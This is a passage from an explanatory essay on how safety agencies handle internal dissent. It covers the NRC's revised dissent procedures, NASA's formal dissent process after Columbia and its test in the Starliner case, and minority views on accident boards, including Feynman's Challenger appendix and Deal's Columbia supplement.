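The NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs*, dated 10 July 2025, describes to Congress how the agency would handle these challenges. Under an interim policy, employees would first try informal discussion and the Open Door Policy, which lets staff take a concern to any manager. The agency would then have 20 days to resolve a non-concurrence and 30 days to resolve a differing professional opinion (DPO). Using an analysis tool, it would rate the significance of each issue as low, medium or high. It would document and close low-rated issues without further action, review medium-rated ones for gaps in the regulations or guidance and for possible breaches of the rules, and pass high-rated ones to other processes, such as the one it uses for urgent risk decisions about reactors.

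The same policy eliminated appeals. The NRC argued that they weren't worth the resources they took. Since 2008 employees had filed 63 DPOs and appealed in 25 cases, and only one appeal had led to a different outcome. That is a low rate if appeals are meant to correct mistakes, but it doesn't show that the other 24 decisions were right, because the official hearing the appeal could rely on the original panel and had the first official's written defence. Nor does it measure whether office directors wrote more careful decisions because they knew their superior might read them.

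On 6 March 2026 the agency introduced a revised programme with even shorter targets. Nuclear News reported a goal of 11 to 21 business days for a DPO, down from 135. Mike King, the executive director for operations, said that staff use the two procedures at most ten times a year, but that the NRC had been slow to settle the cases and many were "not all that safety significant". Under the new rules, the staff assigned to a case first check whether the agency has already dealt with the same issue, and they work on nothing else until they finish. King said that reviews would remain as thorough as before. The NRC had tried the process on two non-concurrences, which took an average of 7.5 business days. Those trials involved drafts, so they are weak evidence of how well the agency can re-examine a settled position that quickly.

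Some of the time savings must be real, because an employee who does panel work on top of her ordinary job will take months over something she could finish in weeks. A hazard rated high may also now get attention sooner than it would under a 75-day panel review. But 21 days is less than a third of the time the 2023 directive allowed for the panel alone. In its account to Congress, the NRC mentioned neither the panel nor the author's right to propose a member, and described only a review that would inform the decision-maker.

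The rating also matters more than it used to. Under the 2023 directive, the author's estimate of safety significance went to the panel with her argument. Now a low rating closes the case, and under the interim policy the author cannot appeal. That is sensible for a trivial complaint, but in a dispute like Peck's, the parties disagree about how much the new information matters, so an initial rating would decide much of the case before anyone had reviewed it.

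The reorganisation has changed the offices around the two dissent programmes but has not abolished either programme. The agency announced it on 4 February 2026 (Nuclear News, *NRC reorganization aims to speed up licensing*, 2026) and revised both dissent procedures a month later. The restructuring began around July and created an Office of Advanced Reactors and an Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector (Nuclear News, *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization*, 2026). Under the 2023 directive, each case goes to the head of the office that issued the disputed document, so some challenges to older documents may now go to an official who inherited the disputed position and has less reason to defend it.

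Outsiders can easily miss the changes because the NRC can revise a directive through an internal notice, called a Yellow Announcement, without reissuing the text. A line at the top of Management Directive 10.159 refers readers to an index of these notices on the agency's internal network, but the 2023 text below it still sets a goal of 135 business days and explains how to appeal.

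## How does a disagreement climb NASA's chain of command?

NASA sends a disagreement up through its managers, whereas the NRC for decades answered a formal challenge by asking a panel of colleagues to study it. At NASA, the dissenter and the person she disagrees with write up the dispute together and present it one level up. She can keep appealing until she reaches the Administrator, who heads the agency. NASA adopted this procedure a few years after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During that flight, engineers asked for photographs of a damaged wing, but their managers never obtained them.

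### The photographs of Columbia's wing

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Cameras filmed the strike, but the footage did not show what it had done to the wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a team to assess the damage, and they wanted the US military to photograph the shuttle in orbit.

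The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which published its report that August, counted three requests for photographs. The head of the group that analysed the launch films asked a shuttle manager in person on the second day of the flight. A manager at the main shuttle contractor asked by telephone some days later, and Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the damage team, asked by email. One shuttle manager began approaching the Defense Department. Then Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, asked colleagues who required the photographs. None of them said they did, and NASA withdrew the request. The engineers took this as a refusal, although according to the board, Ham had not meant it as an answer to them.

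The engineers believed they had to show a mandatory need for the photographs, but they needed the photographs to learn how bad the damage was and so whether such a need existed. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible and showed it to a colleague, but did not send it. He later explained that he had not wanted to bypass his superiors. The team instead used a computer model built for much smaller debris and reported no danger to the flight. The summary given to the mission managers left out most of the team's doubts. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing during re-entry and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

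The board attributed the engineers' silence to the conduct of managers and safety staff, not to timidity. Managers had expected engineers to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, the same reversal of the burden of proof that Lund noticed after Challenger. Safety staff attended the meetings but did not speak up for colleagues who had doubts. Managers said they welcomed concerns but ran the meetings in a way that made it hard to raise any.

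In the managers' defence, foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and some managers thought nobody could repair a damaged wing in orbit anyway. NASA studied the question at the board's request and concluded that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been very risky but perhaps possible if managers had known of the damage within the first week, so the photographs might have saved the crew.

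### Engineers outside the programme's chain

The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every waiver, meaning permission to fly without meeting a requirement. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023), a set of slides for engineers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, quotes the recommendation and adds that the board wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for schedule or cost. A programme manager has to deliver on time and within budget, and an engineer paid from that budget has a reason to go along with the manager's view of a risk.

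NASA first responded with a system of warrants, modelled on the US Navy's submarine safety programme, for selected engineers who would be independent of the programmes. It later moved towards Goddard's existing arrangement, in which engineers work on a project but belong to a separate engineering department with its own managers. It also extended the idea of independent engineers from the shuttle to all its programmes and projects.

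NASA now has three technical authorities, one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medicine. Each is a line of officials who hold power delegated from the Administrator. The engineering line runs from the Administrator through the associate administrator, the chief engineer and the directors of NASA's centres to the lead systems engineer on each project. These officials sit on the boards that make a project's decisions. They rule on requests to depart from the technical requirements in their charge, and the programmes they oversee do not fund them. According to Hyde and colleagues, an engineer who gives a project direction in this role should speak for the engineering community, not only for herself.

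A technical authority can refuse a waiver, but the programme manager remains responsible for the programme's safety and success. The two roles are also less separate than the board's wording suggests. At Goddard, the heads of engineering and flight projects both work under the centre director, who is several levels below the Administrator and has an interest in keeping the centre's projects going.

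### Which disagreements qualify

NASA's *Governance and Strategic Management Handbook*, NPD 1000.0C (NASA, 2020), sets out the dissent procedure. NASA amended the handbook in December 2023 and set it to expire on 29 January 2025, so a later edition may differ in detail. A formal dissent is a substantive disagreement with a decision or action that someone judges not to be in NASA's best interest, and the disagreement must be important enough to warrant prompt review and a decision by higher management.

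A team member facing a decision can agree with it, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and raise a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ's*, training material from the procedure's first years, gives examples of remarks that don't justify a formal dissent, such as "I disagree but I can live with it." The dissenter alone decides whether the matter is important enough for a formal dissent, and nobody screens the filing as the NRC's programme manager does. The dissenter must still have a clear and sound rationale, not just "vague or unyielding opposition".

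The middle choice is close to the one Boisjoly made the night before the Challenger launch. An engineer who makes it today still leaves no formal record, because the procedure starts only when someone asks for it. Ten engineers could each have serious doubts but barely accept the decision, and the file would contain no dissent.

Hyde and colleagues complain of a related problem they call "churn". The most frequent kind, they write, occurs when a programme has accepted a risk and people keep arguing about it, but nobody files a formal dissent to force a resolution. They also count as churn threats to file that hold up a programme's decisions, and continued objections from someone who has already taken a dissent as high as she wanted to. So at Goddard the procedure also helps managers by ending the argument. The label may be fair when the reviewer understood the point and rejected it. But it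 would also fit an engineer who keeps raising a real hazard, and the slides offer no way to distinguish the two cases except by asking whether she has filed.

The slides make the technical authorities responsible for finding people who disagree. The authorities are supposed to help settle the matter within the project, explain the dissenter's reasoning to the project manager and, if she files a dissent, guide her through the process. In a safety message, *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA's safety office also urges programme and project managers to seek out dissent. If someone had done that on Columbia, Rocha would not have had to choose between sending his email and dropping the matter.

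### A memo that both sides write

Once the dissenter asks for the procedure, she and the people she disagrees with prepare a single memorandum. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007), a slide deck on the space flight programme rules that introduced the procedure, describes the memo's contents. The memo defines the issue, lists the facts both parties accept, and gives each side's position with reasons, consequences and a recommendation. A representative of each view approves it, the organisations affected concur, and it goes to the next level of management. In an emergency the two sides can present the same information orally and write it up afterwards.

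The joint memo is the most distinctive part of the procedure, because at the NRC the employee and the agency write separate sections of a form. According to NASA, other programmes had found that putting a dispute in writing makes it less personal and often settles it before it goes higher, and that when it doesn't, the next manager gets a clear account to decide on. The joint memo also stops a manager from passing on a weakened version of the objection. In Columbia's case, the list of agreed facts would have had to include that nobody knew the condition of the wing.

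The requirement means the dissenter has to negotiate with the person whose decision she opposes, often a more senior one, and she cannot do that anonymously. Agreeing on the facts can also be hard if, say, the two sides disagree about whether a test is relevant. NASA's published steps don't cover what happens if they cannot agree on a text.

The dispute then climbs. If it lies within the programme's own management, or within one technical authority, it goes up that line only. If an engineer in a technical authority opposes a programme manager, it goes up both lines at once, and at each level the counterparts in the two lines try to settle it. The dispute moves higher if they can't, or if the dissenter is dissatisfied with the process or the outcome. Managers one step above those who are deciding get notice of the case, so that they can step in early or at least know about it in advance. NASA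 gave an example that starts in one part, or element, of a larger project:

| Where the parties try to settle it | Who receives notice |
|---|---|
| Project | Programme |
| Programme | Mission directorate and chief engineers |
| Mission directorate and chief engineer | Administrator |

A mission directorate is the headquarters division in charge of a field such as science or space operations.

This notice rule addresses what happened before Challenger. Under the procedure, Mulloy could still have rejected the engineers' objection, but once they had made it formal, he could not have kept it from the managers above him.

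Whoever rules on the dissent writes the decision on the memo and gives it to the dissenter and the managers who received notice. The memo then joins the programme's records. Under the handbook, an official who overrules a lower one or rejects a dissent under appeal must explain the decision to the person who raised the issue and to the officials above. NASA lists no step for publishing the file. The handbook's section on formal dissent forbids suppression and retribution but, unlike the NRC, does not list places where a dissenter can complain of reprisal.

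### Does the work stop?

According to NASA's 2007 slides, a project may act despite a dissent from a technical authority. The parties should settle the matter first whenever possible. But the manager may "proceed at risk" while the dissent is under review if she thinks this serves the project best. Before acting, she must inform the next level of both lines, since people at that level may have to judge the dissent later.

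A formal dissent is therefore not a veto. Separately, NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance, or someone he delegates, may suspend any operation in an extreme case, where the risk to people, property or the mission is unacceptable. NASA specified that the dissent procedure does not weaken this power. An engineer can't use it herself, but she can try to persuade someone who has it.

Proceeding at risk makes sense for decisions a project can undo, such as ordering a part while people argue about its design. It gives much less protection before a launch or re-entry, because a review that finishes afterwards can only establish who was right. The dissenter then depends on the notice arriving in time and on a senior manager being willing to order a delay.

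### What changed in 2020

Until 2020 NASA called the procedure "dissenting opinion". Associate administrator Stephen Jurczyk replaced the term in a memo of 18 June that year (NASA, 2020), on the grounds that "opinion" implied that a dissent could rest on something other than data. He also made more important changes in the memo.

A team from the three technical authorities proposed letting each NASA centre settle dissents itself. NASA's leaders refused because this would have removed the right to take a dissent as far as the Administrator. Instead, they added a faster route to keep urgent cases from waiting too long for a decision. If a centre director judges that a dissent needs an expedited ruling, the director can now send it directly to the head of the mission directorate or to the associate administrator, without a full council meeting. The dissenter has no right to this faster route.

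Jurczyk also told every centre to keep a list of its formal dissents, showing the status of each one and the level of management it had reached. He repeated that at least two levels of management above the original decision must hear of a dissent, and noted that the technical authorities were now responsible for running the process. The lists help people learn from past cases because they show how many dissents a centre has had and how many are still open. Without them, a reader would have to know which project's records to search for a memo.

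The memo's emphasis on data is harder to defend. NASA wrote that it expects any dissent about a programme decision to rest on data. Rocha's team lacked data because managers had not obtained the photographs, and Boisjoly had also been short of data. The handbook's test is broader. It requires a clear and sound rationale, and "we don't know how large the hole is, and we can find out" would pass. An engineer who has read only the memo might reasonably conclude that she needs data before she can object to a refusal to collect it.

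Three years after the renaming, the amended handbook still used the old name, "dissenting opinion process," in its passage on technical authority.

### An email about the X-43A

NASA's first attempts to handle dissent after Columbia predated the procedure. One concerned the X-43A, a small unmanned aircraft designed to fly at several times the speed of sound after a rocket boosted it to speed. NASA lost the first one in 2001. As the project prepared a second flight, someone emailed a dissenting opinion to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, a new group of specialists who assess problems independently of the programmes. SpaceNews' *Director of NASA's Engineering and Safety Center* lists the X-43A among the centre's initial assessments.

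According to the email, the project had not properly dealt with the aerodynamics of flight near the speed of sound, and the vehicle could go out of control. The project hadn't quantified everything that contributed to the first failure or corrected known errors in its test and computer data. It also needed to establish how wind-tunnel results scale up to real flight. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2004) records the case as lesson 1413.

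The centre's director negotiated with the manager in charge of the return to flight, and they agreed to refer the issues to the flight readiness review rather than have the centre rule on the argument. The review was a committee from outside the project that was already examining whether the aircraft was fit to fly. It could formally request action from the project and wait for its reply, and it reported separately to the board that approved flights. The specialists then checked that the committee had investigated the dissent and responded to it.

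NASA praised this review because it ran over a period of time, with room for questions and answers, whereas a single large meeting tends to end in a rubber stamp. It drew the lesson that safety improves when a well-founded dissent reaches an effective champion. That is plausible, but the case doesn't prove it. NASA dated the lesson 18 March 2004, nine days before the X-43A's successful second flight, and even that success could not have shown whether the dissenter was right. The lesson also doesn't record what the committee concluded about the aerodynamics.

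The lesson shows how much depended on one person knowing where to send an email. NASA had no agency-wide way of handling dissent, and the lesson recommended creating one, with rules on when to refer a dissent to an existing review and how to follow it up. It also warned that the agency could spend a lot of effort on "phantom issues".

### Starliner

The best-documented recent test of NASA's arrangements is the first crewed flight of Starliner, Boeing's capsule for carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. It launched on 5 June 2024 with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station, and it could dock only after some of them recovered. For weeks NASA and Boeing argued about whether the two astronauts should come home in it. NASA brought the capsule back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule the following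 March.

In February 2025 NASA appointed an independent team to investigate, and it published the team's report on 19 February 2026. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that the team interviewed 66 people about how the organisations had made decisions. Technical staff had felt they had too little time to study the data. The managers' meetings had no published agenda, so people went to every one in case it decided how the crew would come home. Some felt that NASA had to show that the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove that it was safe. This is the same reversal of the burden of proof as in Challenger and Columbia, repeated by a third generation of managers whose training had covered both accidents.

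Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes the findings on dissent. Leaders of Boeing and of NASA's commercial crew programme, which buys flights from private companies, had kept signalling that they were ready to bring the astronauts back in Starliner. Many colleagues thought this premature and saw it as a dismissal of their concerns about the thrusters. Some stopped arguing, and one interviewee remembered people saying "Why bother?" Another compared opposing the favoured position to "pushing a rock uphill". The technical authorities, officials whom NASA had made independent so that managers would have to listen to them, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their contributions. Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* adds that witnesses described yelling in meetings and people berating safety engineers with their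 microphones muted.

Investigators gathered these recollections after the decision had gone against the programme's leaders, and interviewees may have exaggerated them. But so many people raised the behaviour without prompting that a few grudges are unlikely to explain their accounts.

Little of this account concerns formal dissent. The Space Review reported that about a week and a half before the decision, as rumours of formal dissents circulated, NASA officials told reporters that there was no consensus yet and so nothing to dissent from. Russ DeLoach, the chief of safety and mission assurance, recalled that most people had just wanted more data. His account is consistent with the procedure as Goddard teaches it, which allows a formal dissent once somebody has made a decision. The 2007 training material was broader and also covered pending decisions and planned actions. Under the narrower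 reading, an engineer who is pressed for two months to accept a risk can't file a formal dissent until the decision is made at the end, and by then she may have given up.

It was also unclear who would make the decision. NASA did not declare the thruster failures a mishap while the capsule was in orbit, a step that would have triggered set rules about authority. Members of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside group that advises NASA and Congress, criticised this in December 2025. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said Boeing and the programme had signalled that they expected a return on Starliner, while other parts of NASA did not agree (*Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*). Unclear authority makes it hard to take a dispute to the next level up, because nobody is sure which level it is on.

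Still, the people with doubts got what they wanted. In the passages that Roberto quotes, the investigators write that it took "governance intervention" to ensure further data analysis before the final decision, and they mention no formal dissent. The intervention seems to have given the technical authorities their hearing. During the empty return, one of the crew module's thrusters failed, leaving a single thruster for that axis of control. Losing that one too would have killed a crew. The failure supports the cautious decision less than it might seem to, because the argument while the capsule was in orbit had been about different thrusters, on the service module.

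### When the pressure comes from the top

The procedure relies on a manager higher up having less at stake than the one who made the decision. That was a fair assumption for Columbia, but it fits Starliner less well. Rocha's objection would have reached people who had no part in cancelling the Columbia photographs, and a telephone call could have reversed the decision. In the Starliner case, the investigators named as a root cause the programme's wish to have two companies able to fly astronauts, which led it to accept more risk. NASA (2026) conceded in its announcement that it had let this aim influence engineering and operational decisions. Having two providers was also the agency's policy, so a dissenter who appealed one or two levels up would have met managers who shared the goal.

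Jared Isaacman, who became Administrator after the flight, said the leadership failures went up to Bill Nelson, the Administrator at the time. It is easy to criticize a predecessor, but Isaacman's complaint was that Nelson had been too distant, when he could have brought people's attention back to the crew. Everyone's right to appeal to the Administrator does little good if nobody files an appeal and he doesn't step in himself.

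In July 2025, more than 280 current and former NASA employees, many of them anonymously, backed an open letter that used the language of formal dissent against the agency's leadership. They addressed the letter, *The Voyager Declaration*, to Sean Duffy, the transport secretary, who had just become NASA's acting head. They dissented from cuts to staff and research, the closing of missions that Congress had funded, and changes to technical authority made for reasons other than safety. NASA answered that any staff reductions would protect safety-critical jobs.

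The handbook covers disagreements "of any nature", including institutional ones, but the letter's form made it hard to treat as a formal dissent. A formal dissent needs an identifiable dissenter who can write the memo with someone on the other side, which an anonymous signatory or a former employee cannot easily do. The letter also covered a whole set of policies, so there was no single decision to review. And it began at the Administrator's office, the last step in the procedure. An appeal there against the Administrator's own policy only asks him to reconsider, and if he refuses, the requirement to explain himself to the officials above him has no effect, because no one at NASA is above him.

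The technical authorities have the same weakness. The programmes don't fund them, which protects them from a programme manager who wants to launch, but their power comes from the Administrator, who can narrow it or reduce their staff. The signatories who objected to changes in technical authority were defending the part of the system that had got Starliner's doubters a hearing, and they had to persuade the Administrator, who could make those changes.

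A dissenter in that position can still get her dissent recorded if she files it under her own name against one specific decision. NASA would then have a memo with the agreed facts and the Administrator's reasons, and an entry in her centre's list. These records don't ensure that anyone outside the agency will act on the dissent. The safety advisory panel, which Congress set up after the Apollo 1 fire of 1967, can question NASA's decisions in public, as it did over Starliner two months before NASA released its own report.

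## What happens when a member of an accident board disagrees with its report?

Boards made up largely of people from outside NASA investigated the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and their members disagreed too. A NASA engineer who dissents can take her case to a higher manager, but no official above the board decides which member is right. A dissenting member can try to persuade his colleagues, refuse to sign the report, or have his own view published.

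### Appendices, minority reports and statements

A board can print a member's view in an appendix under the member's own name without calling it a dissent. Members who don't accept all the findings can sign a minority report, which openly contradicts the main one. At the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, members vote on each report, and any of them can attach a statement. A dissenting statement opposes all or part of the report. A member who files a concurring statement accepts the report but may still dispute a finding.

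The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its main report, Volume I, in August 2003 and several volumes of supporting papers that October. *Report Volume II* (2003) opens with a notice that conclusions the board had not adopted are "included for the record", and that Volume I takes precedence if the two conflict. So a member could publish a contrary recommendation in Volume II without changing the board's official advice.

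In July 2003, about a month before the main report came out, NASA set up an outside group to check whether it carried out the recommendations that the board wanted completed before the shuttle flew again. If members disagreed about whether NASA had met a recommendation, the group printed the minority views in its report, directly after its verdict (Return to Flight Task Group, 2005). The group's charter also let members make observations on safety or readiness to fly, which the group collected in an annex. According to a note on the signature pages, the signatures do not apply to that annex, so members could sign the report without endorsing what their colleagues had written there.

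### Feynman's failure rates

The physicist Richard Feynman, who had questioned Boisjoly at the Challenger hearings, wrote a separate paper on how likely NASA was to lose a shuttle, which the Commission printed as Appendix F of its report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* gives estimates ranging from about 1 in 100 flights to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

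Feynman checked these figures against a count of solid-fuel rocket flights by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. The shuttle had two boosters, which doubled the risk. NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets were unmanned, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

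The shuttle's three main engines burned liquid fuel. In about 250,000 seconds of running they had failed seriously some 16 times, 13 of them in the first half of that period, so the engineers were clearly fixing problems. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a flight, which makes the risk about 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before counting known problems that nobody had solved. Other people's estimates of the risk from the engines differed by a factor of a thousand or more:

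| Who made the estimate | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

These figures complicate the usual story of honest engineers and deluded managers, because the figures from Rocketdyne's engineers were closer to those of NASA's management than to those of Marshall's engineers. Rocketdyne's engineers were judging their own company's product, which perhaps explains the difference.

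Feynman also described how NASA's standards had slipped. The original rule for certifying an engine required two samples to run without failure for twice the certified time. For one set of turbine blades, NASA allowed 1,375 seconds at full power, although inspectors had already found a crack at that running time. NASA then argued that a crack did not count as a failure unless the blade broke. Officials had reasoned similarly about the O-rings. Hot gas had eroded a ring to a third of the depth at which one failed in a test, and they called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that the design had failed.

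He did praise NASA's checking of the shuttle's flight software, which he thought was of the highest quality, and he urged the agency to resist management's recent suggestions to cut back the tests.

Feynman wanted NASA to be honest about risks and costs, and to propose only schedules it could meet, even if the government declined to pay. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, a magazine retelling published long afterwards, the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, tried to make him soften his paper to protect NASA from budget cuts and public disappointment. Feynman threatened to resign if the Commission left it out, and they agreed to include it as an appendix. The appendix appeared in the second volume, with no reply from the other members. Caltech's magazine later printed a lecture by Feynman (1987) about his part in the inquiry and offered to send readers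 a copy of the paper on request.

The later record supports his figure of roughly one failure in a hundred flights. NASA flew the shuttle 110 more times after Challenger and lost Columbia. If the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 had been right, the chance of losing even one shuttle in those flights would have been about 1 in 900. At 1 in 100, NASA should have expected about one loss. One accident can't distinguish 1 in 50 from 1 in 200, but it makes the managers' figure very hard to believe. Foam from the external tank destroyed Columbia by striking the orbiter's wing. Feynman did not foresee this, but he had noted that nobody had made a similar study of the tank or the orbiter.

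### Deal's list of things NASA could ignore

Duane Deal, an Air Force brigadier general, was one of the 13 members of the Columbia board and had worked on a dozen investigations of space and aircraft accidents. In his supplement, Appendix D.a of Volume II, he objected to how the board had ranked its advice, but wrote that he did not mean to refute any part of the main report.

The board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the next flight. It put other problems into a chapter of "observations". Members had examined more than 50 reports on the shuttle written since Challenger and seen that NASA often ignored strong recommendations, so Deal thought it would certainly ignore anything weaker. The board called the observations "weak signals" of possible future problems, which NASA "should" address, while Deal would have written "strong signals" and "must".

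Deal most wanted to turn one of the board's observations into a recommendation. It concerned inspections at the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA prepared the shuttles for launch. He proposed an independent review of the list of mandatory government inspections before the next flight. He also wanted senior staff to have to justify refusing an extra inspection, instead of lower-level staff having to justify adding one. Kennedy's inspectors did almost no unannounced checks, although their job descriptions required them. According to testimony that Deal cited, their manager had threatened people who made such checks, even after an inspector found equipment marked "ground test only" installed on an orbiter.

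Other items concerned hardware. NASA required the rings that attach the boosters to the tank to withstand 1.4 times the greatest load it expected. Tests had shown that several rings were well below the minimum strength, and an official had waived the requirement shortly before Columbia's last launch so that the launch would stay on schedule. The rings did not cause the accident, but Deal wanted NASA to restore the 1.4 factor, which would have ruled out two particular rings as they stood. On an earlier flight, one of the two electrical systems that release the shuttle from the launch pad had not fired. Engineers considered about 25 possible chains of failure, and Deal wanted NASA to evaluate a redesign of the cable.

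He also added subjects that the board had left out, including overtime and security. In one set of interviews, 69 per cent of workers said that overtime, with the stress it caused at home and at work, had become a significant factor in their working lives. Finished booster segments could wait up to 12 days at a rail yard in Utah, guarded only by occasional patrols and cameras.

Deal told the Associated Press that the text had begun about a week earlier as a minority opinion (*Columbia investigator says report didn't go far enough*, Lawrence Journal-World). He stopped calling it a dissent after many of the 12 other members joined him. He thanked four of them in print for their contributions and editing, including Sally Ride, an astronaut who had also served on the Rogers Commission. He seems to have dropped the label because he had gained supporters, since the criticism remained. Even with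 their support, his proposals did not become the board's recommendations, and the board did not reply to them individually.

The ranking had the effect Deal had worried about. The Return to Flight Task Group, the outside group checking NASA's preparations, assessed the 15 recommendations and one extra measure that NASA had set itself, but none of Deal's proposals. NASA's own plan also covered other improvements, but the group did not independently verify it, so the group did not assess anything NASA did about the rings or the inspections.

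### Nineteen pages outside the signatures

The Task Group had 25 voting members and one non-voting member. It finished its assessments in June 2005 and concluded that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations. NASA had not stopped the tank shedding debris, toughened the orbiter enough to survive an impact, or developed a reliable way to repair the heat shield in orbit. Kestenbaum (2005) reported in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures* that the group nonetheless saw no "show-stopping concerns" before the launch of Discovery that July.

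Fourteen members also wrote individual observations, which filled 28 pages. Seven members writing together accounted for more than 19 of those pages, according to *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005). In *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005) did not dispute the 12 favourable verdicts. They argued that the effort's leadership had been weak and that reading the assessments one at a time made the whole effort look better than it was. They conceded that this criticism went beyond the group's charter, which may explain why it had no obvious place in the main text.

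Their best evidence is a table of launch dates. NASA kept moving the first flight, from 2003 to July 2005, but the target was never more than about a year away and often only a few months. Teams therefore chose repairs they could finish in time. For example, ice could form on a bellows in the pipe that carried liquid oxygen down the tank. NASA first fitted a simple lip to make water drip off, but later had to bring Discovery back from the launch pad to install a heater. It also chose sensors for inspecting the heat shield in orbit before deciding how small a hole they needed to detect. Engineers told the group several times that they would have chosen differently if they had known the shuttle would be grounded for two years.

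The seven were also worried about how NASA calculated risk. To judge the danger from a piece of foam, engineers needed separate models of how it breaks off, how it behaves in the air, where it goes, what the heat shield can withstand, and what re-entry does to the damage. Most of the models gave a single figure with no margin of error, and errors in one model carried over into the next, so nobody could tell how unreliable the final answer was. At a design review in February 2005, a senior manager said that "items don't have to be certified to fly", and nobody at the table contradicted him.

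Crippen and colleagues quoted Feynman's closing line, that "nature cannot be fooled". They also cited the Columbia board's finding that NASA had made little or no progress towards an integrated and independent analysis of the shuttle's risks over two decades, for most of which Feynman's appendix had been in print.

The group's co-chairs, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, answered only at a press conference. According to Harwood, they pointed out that NASA's Administrator, Michael Griffin, had asked for the observations to be included, and that the observations did not represent the whole group. Covey compared NASA's work to making sausages, which isn't pretty to watch, and said that it was easy to find fault in hindsight. Another member, Forrest McCartney, congratulated NASA in the same annex and wrote that "the end result is what counts". Government Executive's *Task force members rap NASA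 effort to return shuttle to flight* (2005) called the seven members' text a minority opinion, although the group had kept that category for disputes over particular recommendations.

The seven wrote their text before Discovery flew, but it was published eight days after the landing, when foam had already come off the tank again. AFP (2005) reported that NASA was unlikely to meet its September target for the next flight while engineers looked for the cause, and the shuttle did not fly again until July 2006. The foam loss supports the main report as much as the annex, because the whole group had warned that the tank would always shed debris. It also supports one specific complaint by the seven, that officials had been calling the modified tank "the safest ever", or even "fixed", when nobody had measured how much safer it was.

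### Pilot fatigue and Flight 3407

The NTSB's members had a narrower disagreement about what had contributed to an accident. On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed on its approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. As the aircraft slowed, the control column shook to warn of a stall. The captain pulled back on it when he should have pushed forward. He had spent the previous night in a crew room at Newark airport, and the first officer had travelled overnight from Seattle.

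In its 2010 report the NTSB named the captain's response as the probable cause. It found that fatigue had probably impaired both pilots but could not determine how much this had contributed to their mistakes, so it left fatigue off the list of contributing factors. Deborah Hersman, who chaired the board, accepted the report but argued in a concurring statement that fatigue belonged on the list. She compared its effects to those of alcohol, which regulators took far more seriously. Christopher Hart and Robert Sumwalt thought the evidence was insufficient, because pilots had made the same kinds of error in accidents where nobody was tired.

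Hersman, Hart and Sumwalt disagreed about the standard of proof. Hart and Sumwalt wanted evidence that fatigue had made a difference on this flight, which investigators can almost never obtain after a crash. Under that standard, reports will rarely list fatigue as a cause, however many accidents it contributes to. Under Hersman's standard, investigators would sometimes blame fatigue for errors that a rested crew would also have made.

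In 2010 Congress required new limits on pilots' working hours, and the Federal Aviation Administration issued them in December 2011. The statement probably had little to do with this, since the agency had started work on the limits in 2009, before the NTSB finished its report. But it did show lawmakers and airlines that the board had disagreed about leaving fatigue off the list.

### Do minority reports weaken a board?

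Rogers seems to have feared harm to NASA more than harm to the Commission. The usual argument for unanimity is that an agency under criticism will use any split to dismiss the whole report. The Task Group's case gives this some support. When the group published its two years of work, its co-chairs had to distance themselves from seven colleagues, and the headlines were about the seven.

But the split did not give NASA an excuse to do less, because the seven were harsher than the main report. Deal and Feynman also wanted more from NASA than their boards had demanded, and neither disputed his board's finding on the cause. A dissent would be more dangerous if the member thought the board had blamed the wrong part, because a manufacturer could quote him to avoid an expensive repair.

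The claim that minority reports preserve information has stronger support. Without the appendix, readers of the Commission's report would not have seen Feynman's comparison of the engine estimates, and the table of launch dates reached the public only through the annex. But these examples are favourable. People remember Feynman's appendix partly because he was right, and nobody has collected the minority reports that were mistaken.

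Luck also helped get the criticisms into print. Feynman was a Nobel laureate, and his resignation would have embarrassed the Commission. The seven had an Administrator who asked for their views even though they were criticising his agency. An NTSB member needs neither advantage, because the NTSB routinely prints members' statements.

None of the three groups that examined NASA attached a reply to the objections it printed. Several other board members shared General Deal's views, but the board printed them in an appendix with a notice that Volume I took precedence. At the NRC, an employee who files a non-concurrence can ask for a written evaluation, which is kept in the same file as her objection.

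## Must a safety board agree, or can it record a minority view?

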